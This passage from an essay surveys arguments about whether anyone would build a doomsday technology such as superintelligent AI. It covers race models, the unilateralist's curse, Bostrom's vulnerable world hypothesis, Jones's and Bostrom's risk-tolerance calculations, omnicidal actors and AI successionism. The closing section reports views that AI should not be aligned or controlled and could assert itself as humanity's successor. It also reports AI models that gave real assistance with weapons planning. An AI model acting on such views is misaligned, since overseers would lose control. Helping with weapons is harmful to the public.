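This can be consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that two firms are in most danger when they can't see each other well, because the two models are about different kinds of knowledge. A competitor has reason to hurry when it learns that its rival is almost as good, and reason to stop when it learns that the rival has stopped. In principle, a pact could avoid the first effect and keep the second by letting inspectors confirm a halt without revealing how far each side had got.

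Full enmity is also a strange attitude for people who want to live, because it means they consider a rival's success as bad as everyone dying. The highest risks in the table depend on this assumption. People with an ordinary wish to survive would have lower enmity and take more care. But five teams at half enmity, who greatly prefer a rival's success to a disaster, still run that 60% risk if the maximum skill is 1.

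### When everyone means well

A group can build something disastrous even without rivalry. Suppose that 20 developers care only about the good of humanity, that a project is in fact unsafe, and that each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one goes ahead.

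Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and does it. In a real case, a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly remarking that a few "could do little harm". Plenty of other people could have introduced wild rabbits and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

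The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Pinker may well be right that most engineers are careful, but when any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether the technology gets built.

The 64% figure holds only if the developers make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same papers and share blind spots, the probability falls. In the extreme case it is only 5%, but all 20 would then go ahead together.

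Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Before going ahead, they should ask what it would mean if everybody else had decided against it. In one version of their model, if only one person could act, that person should proceed if the project looks even slightly good. With four possible actors, each should proceed only if it looks good by a margin as large as the typical error in their estimates. This advice would help a great deal if people followed it, but they would first have to notice that they are in this situation, and Austin presumably didn't.

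The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to using the unilateralist's curse as a reason to hold people back. The objection has some merit. When a project is good, it helps to have many people who can start it, because if a few are too cautious, someone else will do it. The curse can also prevent good projects. If a treaty needs every country's signature, a single mistaken pessimist can block it, so the same problem that makes a dangerous project likely to start can make an agreement against it hard to reach. Letting people act without permission may well be best for most inventions, because the successes can make up for the failures, though not for one that kills everyone.

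### Why evolution supplies no brake

LeCun and Zador trace the survival instinct to evolution, and they are probably right about individual self-preservation. But evolution does not reliably protect a species, even though everyone alive descends from an unbroken line of survivors. Natural selection favors a trait when its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbors do, and this can continue while the whole population shrinks. In the extreme case, called evolutionary suicide, traits that benefit individuals drive their population extinct.

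If the fish in a lake live on a slow-growing plant, a fish that eats faster than the others grows bigger and lays more eggs. After some generations nearly all the fish eat fast, and they strip the plants faster than the plants can regrow. Each fish, like the tenth company in the race, adds very little to the danger. A fish that ate less would not save the plants, because the others would eat what it left, and it would lay fewer eggs. Selection therefore keeps favoring fast eaters until the food runs out and all the fish starve.

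If there are many lakes, evolution can sometimes correct this. The greedy populations die out, more restrained fish move in from other lakes, and restraint spreads. But humanity has only one lake. Bostrom observes that no human civilization appears to have been destroyed by its own inventions, so restraint could not have evolved through a series of such disasters.

People can still care whether humanity survives. Unlike fish, they love their grandchildren, understand probabilities and sign treaties. But they have to act on their concern for the species through reasoning and institutions, because natural selection had little opportunity to make that concern an instinct like the fear of falling.

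### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the most general version of the problem, is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, policing and global governance are weak, and people's motives vary.

Some of the dangers he considers come from the few people who would destroy civilization on purpose, but ordinary motives are enough to cause his types 2a and 2b.

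In type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a nuclear stand-off in which striking first is safe. By the mid-1960s, both America and the Soviet Union could expect to retaliate after an attack, largely because neither could find and destroy all of the other's missile submarines. Each therefore had a strong reason not to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have survived mostly unharmed, or at least believed it would, and the other would have been destroyed. Either government might then have started a nuclear war, even if it wanted only to live, for fear that the other was about to.

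The harm can also be a risk rather than a certainty. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculations indicated that it wouldn't. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1% chance of ending all life, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years of study. The bomb project's leaders would presumably have wanted the world to wait. But they would also have feared that a 1% risk wouldn't deter Hitler, so they might have decided to test the bomb before he could.

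In type 2b, many people each do a little harm, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, with the world heading for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. No single driver or factory would have mattered much. He then imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. Making people twice as altruistic might raise that threshold to 2%, which would help only if the actual saving fell between the two figures.

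Better policing at home does little about type 2a, because the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom thinks addressing it requires global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Type 2b also requires such governance if some states refuse to control harmful activities within their borders.

### The critics

Bostrom says it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't say that it is true. It is hard to refute because he sets no date for the dangerous technology, so another century without a disaster would be weak evidence against it. That makes it a poor prediction, though it may still be a good reason to take precautions.

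His picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, with luck explaining why nobody has yet drawn a black one, has also been criticized. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that luck is hard to prove and that engineers don't invent things at random but build step by step on what exists. Researchers could therefore map the technologies that lie ahead, find the dangerous ones and leave them alone. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic. The owner has no idea which of its thousands of parts has failed, but the mechanic's mental map of the car is good enough to find out.

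Ćirković means this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and it would be valuable where people might stumble on a danger. It would help less in a race, because rivals often know exactly where the danger is. Teller's worry was known before anyone tested a bomb, and in Bostrom's version of the story, knowing about it might not have been enough to stop the test.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an opposing view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". On this view, it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or global governance. Science does good overall, and governments only need to restrict obviously harmful uses, such as leaded gasoline. Nielsen held a similar view for most of his life.

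Experience so far fits a friendly world quite well, but Nielsen gives an example of why experience might mislead. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, since carbon dioxide puts fires out, and would have every reason to think their world was friendly. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once somebody knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could start a fire that consumed everything in its path.

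Defenders of rapid progress answer that inventions can protect people as well as endanger them. Better vaccines and masks might deal with an engineered disease without anybody watching every laboratory, and faster research would bring them sooner. This is a strong point about diseases, but a vaccine would have to reach billions of people before an attack, and a weapon may only need to work once, in one place. Nielsen also notes that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Rivals in a hurry are unlikely to supply more unless somebody pays them to.

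Another hope is that states will cooperate once the danger is plain enough. Bostrom replies that during the Cold War both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A dangerous technology might leave states far less time. But the superpowers did avoid a nuclear war, so perhaps limited cooperation was enough. How reassuring this is depends on how much they owed to luck, which historians still dispute.

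The most serious objection to a world government is that it might be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. A government strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also crush every opponent, and if the wrong people captured it, there would be no other country to flee to. If their rule became permanent, that would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers but doesn't say whether the protection would be worth them.

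But a race between a few large developers may not require anything so drastic. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no government above them, yet they stop if each can quickly see that the other has stopped and if each is confident enough that its rival is sane.

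## The view that accepting the danger can be a reasoned gamble

A developer with no rivals might still build a machine that could kill everyone, because stopping would mean giving up whatever good the machine might do. People who want to live accept some risk of death for other things they want, such as when they drive to a restaurant. If the machine might also cure their diseases and stop them from aging, their wish to live becomes a reason to build it.

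How much risk would be worth taking then depends a great deal on whether the benefit is money or years of life.

### Getting richer at the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the American average for the past 150 years. Each year of running it carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to run the AI and keeps the wealth if humanity survives.

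To weigh growth against danger, Jones puts a dollar value on a year of life. Economists commonly value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. A 1% chance of losing something worth six times your consumption is equivalent to losing 6% of your consumption. The growth adds 10%, so the AI is worth running.

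The gamble gradually becomes less worthwhile as people get richer. An extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the value of a year of life rises to seven times their annual consumption, then eight. When it reaches ten times, the expected loss from a 1% yearly risk equals the gain from 10% growth, and society should stop taking the risk. In general, society should stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk.

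How soon society reaches that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1, known as log utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Then *v* rises from 6 to 10 only when the natural logarithm of consumption has risen by 4, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. This takes 40 years at 10% a year. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer.

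With a coefficient of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk. It stops then because welfare now has a ceiling. If being dead scores 0 in Jones's model, an average American life scores 6, and a life with infinite consumption would score only 7. It makes little sense to risk much of the 6 to gain part of one more point.

At 2% a year, the risk from running the AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the AI adds only 10%, so society never switches it on, even with log utility. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%. Nobody knows the real risk to within a factor of two, but with log utility, doubling the assumed risk from 1% to 2% takes society from running the AI for forty years to never running it.

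Jones's formula also implies that richer and poorer people would disagree about the gamble. With a coefficient of 2, people who consume half the American average would value a year of life at two and a half times their own consumption, and would run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. People who consume twice the average would value it at thirteen times their own consumption, and would refuse at a 1% risk. If money were the main attraction, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the people most reluctant to build it.

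Economists' models support far more caution under other assumptions about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers an extinction risk that starts close to zero and grows over time. A planner acting for everyone would give up almost all consumption to avoid it. Even if the risk stops growing while it still looks almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share.

### When the benefit is a longer life

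An AI capable of such growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows by 10% or becomes infinite at once, and people may also live twice as long. These are the highest risks worth taking:

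| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, but doubling the length of life raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. The benefit of extra years isn't capped in the way the benefit of extra money is, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

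With log utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust the one-in-three figure too, since both results depend on the value of extra consumption falling slowly as people get richer.

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also doubles lifespans. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% in the first case and rises from 30% to 91% in the second. It rises because every later generation also lives longer. Part of the increase comes from a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. In a simpler example, with the same number of births every year and no discounting of the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of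 up to 50%.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom, who warned about dangerous inventions in his vulnerable world hypothesis, has since made the best-known case for gambling on one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is partly a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He told WIRED that he is "a fretful optimist" and that some of the doomers' arguments have irked him, according to Futurism's *Matrix Math*.

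Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without the operation, and may live for many years if it works. Refusing surgery because it is dangerous ignores the danger of the disease.

He puts numbers on this by supposing that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured aging might give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, for as long as they lived. Their life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

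(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so the launch increases life expectancy at any risk below about 97%. At 97%, people would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they could expect without the launch.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could be well below either threshold.

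In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom warned that it would be highly misleading to say his model shows a 97% risk to be "acceptable". The model shows only what raises average life expectancy under its assumptions. He points out that most people would turn down a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. The 97% figure depends on valuing the thousandth year of a life as much as the next one, which few people do.

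### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make a superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year and that people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the added safety outweighs the loss of the people who die too early to benefit.

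His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*), where *m₀* is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), *m₁* is the rate with it (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already lower than that, there is no reason to wait.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
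|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 21.3 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

Very slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch at once, since waiting barely reduces the danger. Very fast progress soon removes most of the danger, so the wait is short. Long waits make sense when the danger starts high and falls slowly. The figures in the second column are alarming. If safety improves by 5% a year, the best plan for people alive today carries a one-in-three chance of killing them all.

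The formula's constant death rate overstates the harm of a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, less than 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, about a third of the rate in the formula, because most people are still far from old age. At the real rate, if safety improves by 20% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to roughly 3 or 4% instead of 10%.

In Bostrom's refinements, valuing distant years less than near ones usually lengthens the wait, because the centuries that could be gained count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatience can shorten the wait. Valuing extra years less when a life is already long makes people more cautious, but not enough to change the general pattern.

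He also thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have a working system, when they can test it and use it in the research. In most of these cases, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The developer should end the pause soon after a run of good test results, but keep working after bad ones.

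He draws no firm policy conclusions from this. A badly run pause could drive the work into secret military programs or become permanent. It could also let computing power accumulate, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. "Slow to berth" also requires a developer far enough ahead to pause, and he concedes that the leading companies are at most a few months apart.

### Whose lives count

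These life expectancy calculations include only people alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting standpoint, meaning that an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people. From an impersonal standpoint, the lives of everyone who might be born later count too. On this view, the loss from extinction would include eight billion lives and all the generations that could have followed, and a delay of a few decades would be trivial by comparison.

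Whether the gamble seems reasonable depends almost entirely on the standpoint chosen. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom recalls Bostrom's 2013 argument that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, about as many as are lost worldwide in nineteen months. Anyone who accepted this would wait a very long time for a slightly safer machine.

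There are reasons besides selfishness to take the person-affecting standpoint. When a couple decides not to have a child, nobody is worse off, and it would be strange to mourn the child as though it had died. The impersonal standpoint can also demand enormous sacrifices from living people for a tiny reduction in risk. Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting standpoint is the whole truth. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and defends studying one moral view at a time.

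Haggstrom is unimpressed by this defense. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for which half of the analysis he published first, because a policymaker may act on it before the other half appears. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show that the published half is wrong.

A harder problem is that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years, since the average is again 42 years. Nearly everyone would call this an atrocity. Yet the gamble is worse in one respect for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom has answered that the massacre would distribute its results very unequally, and that actively killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to proceed. Both replies are sensible, but they appeal to values that the life-expectancy calculation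 leaves out, and it also leaves out concern for future generations.

Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he notes that this could justify more caution.

Even a modest concern for later generations can delay the launch a lot. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. On Bostrom's formula, a purely self-interested population would launch the technology after about nine years, at a 32% risk, with a life expectancy of 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a 16% risk.

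### Whether anyone agreed

A surgeon asks the patient first, but launching a superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone in the city, including those who had said no. Haggstrom thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

Defenders of a launch could reply that people dying of old age have not consented to a delay either. But doctors need permission to operate, not to hold back, even when holding back is worse for the patient. It would be odd to drop that rule for a launch that could kill everybody.

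People also want things besides their own survival. An eighty-year-old might gain the most from an early launch and still oppose it for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom replies that the grandchild may want an early launch for the sake of the grandparent, so concern for family roughly cancels out. That is plausible among people who are already alive, but not for the wish that there should be great-grandchildren or that humanity should go on, because no living person has an opposing wish that would offset it. Haggstrom rightly calls it paternalism to say that people are confused about what they want and would choose the gamble if they thought clearly.

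### Who would get the extra years

The 97% threshold also depends on every survivor getting the 1,400 years. If only a tenth do and the rest still live for 40 years, the average after a successful launch is 176 years and the threshold falls to 77%. This still looks high, but nine in ten people would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years.

Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off therefore strengthens the case for haste. Under Jones's formula, poorer people have a similar reason to gamble. Both arguments work only if the benefits reach these groups. A poor person who expects the treatments to go to the rich has good reason to want a delay.

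Even if everyone benefits from the technology, the best time to launch it differs with age. By Bostrom's formula, if safety improves by 20% a year, the best time for a person with 10 years left to live is when the risk has fallen to 31%, while for a person with 60 years left it is when the risk has fallen to 7%.

Death may not be the worst outcome. In the models, a failed launch counts as zero years of life, but it could leave people alive under a permanent tyranny. A machine that could keep people healthy for a thousand years could presumably also imprison them for that long. If that would be worse than dying, it should count as less than zero, and the highest risk worth taking falls.

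### Now, never and later

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching, and hardly anyone proposes either. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The timing models partly address this objection by including the option to wait, but their results still depend heavily on what happens to human health during the wait.

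Researchers might slow aging with weaker AI, or with none, and people would then have much less reason to rush to build superintelligence. If such advances gave people 200 more years to live instead of 40, and safety improved by 20% a year, then under Bostrom's formula they should wait until the risk had fallen to about 2% instead of 10%.

Bostrom considers how the best launch date would change if people became healthier before superintelligence was launched. If the world became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most people would live to see it. One set of his calculations assumes that the death rate falls to the level he expects from superintelligence as soon as developers have a system ready. The best pause before launch then gets longer, but not dramatically longer if people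 discount the future by 3% a year.

The case for hurrying depends on how likely such a breakthrough is, but he never estimates that likelihood. The surgery comparison has the same weakness. A patient with months to live can't wait for a better treatment, but most people alive today have decades.

### What the public would accept

Some polling has asked whether people want one possible prize, a much longer healthy life. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes paying a polling service to ask Americans about unusual ideas. One question asked whether they would choose to live forever "in perfect health and youth" if they could change their mind at any time. 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. Asked whether technology to greatly extend healthy life should be "a top priority for humanity", 35% said yes and 35% said no.

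The same series asked whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea. Only 6% thought so, and 75% thought it a bad one. AI that repeatedly improves itself was slightly more popular, with 12% calling it a good idea and 69% a bad one, although it is one of the likelier routes to superintelligence. The samples were small, with 200 to 500 people per question, according to the discussion under *my hobby running deranged surveys*. Several people in that discussion suspected that the wording explained much of the results. For example, someone may want eternal youth for themselves but doubt that the world would be better if everybody had it.

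Other pollsters have found less hostility. In a poll by Public First, 23% of Americans thought that trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the broader statement that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. But people can approve of AI in general without wanting superintelligence.

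Nobody in these polls was asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for a much longer life. There was no mention of danger in the question about living forever, or of longer life in the one about superintelligence. Many respondents may not have connected the two, since only 35% in nablatheta's latest poll thought superhuman AI would ever be possible. Haggstrom guesses that an average person, offered a life of a thousand years at a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030, would think the offer was crazy. He may be wrong, since 66% is a large share. But the polls suggest that Americans would vote against building superintelligence if the vote were held today.

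## People who do not put human survival first

A person may not put human survival first because they wish for extinction, do not mind it, or give it little thought. This casts doubt on the premise that people want to survive, which looked like the safest one in the argument that nobody will build a doomsday technology. Very few people wish for extinction, but with some technologies a few would be enough to cause it.

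### How few it would take

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He explains why they matter with a thought experiment called "easy nukes", in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, making a bomb from the idea proved very difficult and expensive, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.

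Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the physicists it sent home would have guessed the reason. Once the secret was out, people would have started blowing up cities. Governments might then have confiscated the ingredients, paid informants and executed people who kept some. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, rival factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

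This is an example of a type-1 vulnerability, the part of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis that concerns individuals and small groups. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization with it. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

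He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and that no punishment would deter them. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. At that rate, if 100 million people could each destroy a city, the world would lose about 100 cities.

If a single act could kill everyone, far fewer capable people would be enough. If one person in a million is willing, the chance that at least one of *n* capable people is willing is 1 − 0.999999^*n*.

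| People able to do it | Expected number willing | Chance that at least one is willing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99% |

This assumes that capable people are as likely to be willing as anyone else, but they may be more or less willing. Years of training might weed out the unstable, and many who tried would fail. But the FBI concluded that the person who killed five Americans with anthrax letters in 2001 was one of the government's own biological weapons researchers.

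Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people who want destruction would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization with the technology. It could be one, a thousand, or a million, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities span three powers of ten, halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster in about a tenth of cases, and if they span six, in about a twentieth.

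Screening would help more while only a few specialists could use the technology. Once more people could use it, governments would have to catch people before they acted. Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that an AI monitors for suspicious behavior.

For now, a lone misanthrope can't build a superintelligence. Such a person poses a greater danger by engineering a disease or by using an AI that somebody else has built.

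### Who would want to

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that researchers have studied doomsday weapons much more than the people who might use them. In one imaginary world, nearly everyone has access to such weapons, but they are all peaceful. In another, there is only one weapon, but the quarter of the population who can use it are all psychopaths. The second world is much more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons.

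Most terrorists are unlikely to try to destroy the world, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army wanted Northern Ireland, and the Islamic State wanted to rule the Middle East. Torres thinks the same is true of most states, including North Korea, whose leaders would have trouble controlling any territory after a nuclear winter.

Torres worries more about apocalyptic believers who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, environmental extremists who think humanity must be eliminated for nature's sake, and people who, like school shooters, want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Some negative utilitarians might also be dangerous, because they believe morality's ultimate aim is to minimize suffering, and nobody can suffer if nobody exists. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed this out in 1958 as a problem for the theory, and accepting the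 theory is very different from trying to kill everyone.

*Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) distinguishes four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humans to die out.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is probably the best-known group to combine apocalyptic beliefs with serious resources. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final war was coming and that his followers would survive it, so Aum's aims fit the war category better than extinction. Bostrom thinks Aum would probably have used the nuclear and biological weapons it was trying to get.

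Peter Bergen's history of such attempts in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) describes how little Aum achieved. The group had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. It is reassuring that such weapons have been hard to make, but that gives no reason to think nobody would want to use them.

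Bergen fears that AI and synthetic biology will make mass-casualty attacks easier. He cites a test of 27 AI models, published in July 2026, in which a third gave "real assistance" with planning or making a weapon for such an attack. He also notes that creating new viruses still takes special laboratories, and that terrorists have usually preferred guns and trucks.

A doomsday device would be dangerous even if everyone who had one wanted to live. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1% chance per decade of setting one off by accident. The chance of a decade without an accident would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%.

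### The need for chaos

Political scientists have tried to measure how many people want destruction, or at least say they do. *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines a need for chaos as a desire to start anew by destroying the established order. In eight studies, 10,921 Americans rated how strongly they agreed with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". The average score in the first study was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

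High scores were most common among people who crave status and feel they are losing it. Petersen and colleagues think these people hope to gain status after the existing order collapses. If so, human extinction would not help them, because they can only have status if other people survive.

One of the seven statements relates more directly to human survival. It describes fantasizing about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues put all seven statements to about 12,000 people in four countries and grouped the respondents by their pattern of answers.

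| Group | US | UK | Canada | Australia | Average agreement with the disaster fantasy, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Chaos | 69% | 70% | 66% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Rebuilders | 10% | 13% | 8% | 11% | 3.5 |
| Medium Chaos | 17% | 15% | 16% | 21% | 3.7 |
| High Chaos | 5% | 3% | 10% | 8% | 6.1 |

The Rebuilders wanted to tear down institutions but mostly took no pleasure in destruction for its own sake. PsyPost (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that many people who want some chaos imagine rebuilding society without violence. The High Chaos group agreed with almost every statement, including that they get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries.

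Some of these people were surely joking. In America and Britain, people in the Medium Chaos group tended to admit that they don't always take surveys seriously, and if a few percent of respondents were joking, they could make up much of a group as small as High Chaos. Agreeing with any of the seven statements also raises a person's score, so people who agree with whatever they read score high. To check for this, Petersen and colleagues added two statements for which agreement lowers the score, and the distribution of scores hardly changed.

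A bigger doubt is whether people would act on their answers. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people say about themselves, though high scorers also played more aggressively in a game for money. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, offered Americans a choice between saving 2 million of 6 million threatened jobs for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving them all. Other participants saw the same choice described in terms of jobs lost. High scorers tended to gamble when the choice was about jobs saved and to play safe when it was about jobs lost. Someone who only wanted destruction would presumably have gambled both times.

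These doubts give little support to the idea that everyone can be trusted with a doomsday device. The American High Chaos group is 50,000 times as large as Bostrom's one in a million, so his figure would be right if just one in 50,000 of its members would really use such a device, and no survey of this kind could detect so few.

### Those who would welcome a successor

Other people do not want to kill anyone but would accept the end of humanity if the right machines took its place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from the news site Vox of these "AI successionists," who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and possibly its moral superior. They therefore think it would be wrong to keep AI down or even to align it with human values. They believe people should hand over the world to it, even "if that means we go extinct."

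Richard Sutton is among the most eminent people to talk about AI in this way. He won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) lists his four predictions: the world will not reach a consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass current human intelligence, and power will naturally flow to the most intelligent agents. He regards AI as the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe and says, "We should embrace it."

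According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He warns that systems kept in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as our "successors", and compares controlling AI to controlling people, for example by restricting what they may say.

BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a keynote in which Sutton urged people to face AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He wants people and machines to pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, and expects humans to flourish through this cooperation too. So he is not asking for extinction, but he doesn't treat keeping humans in charge as a goal either.

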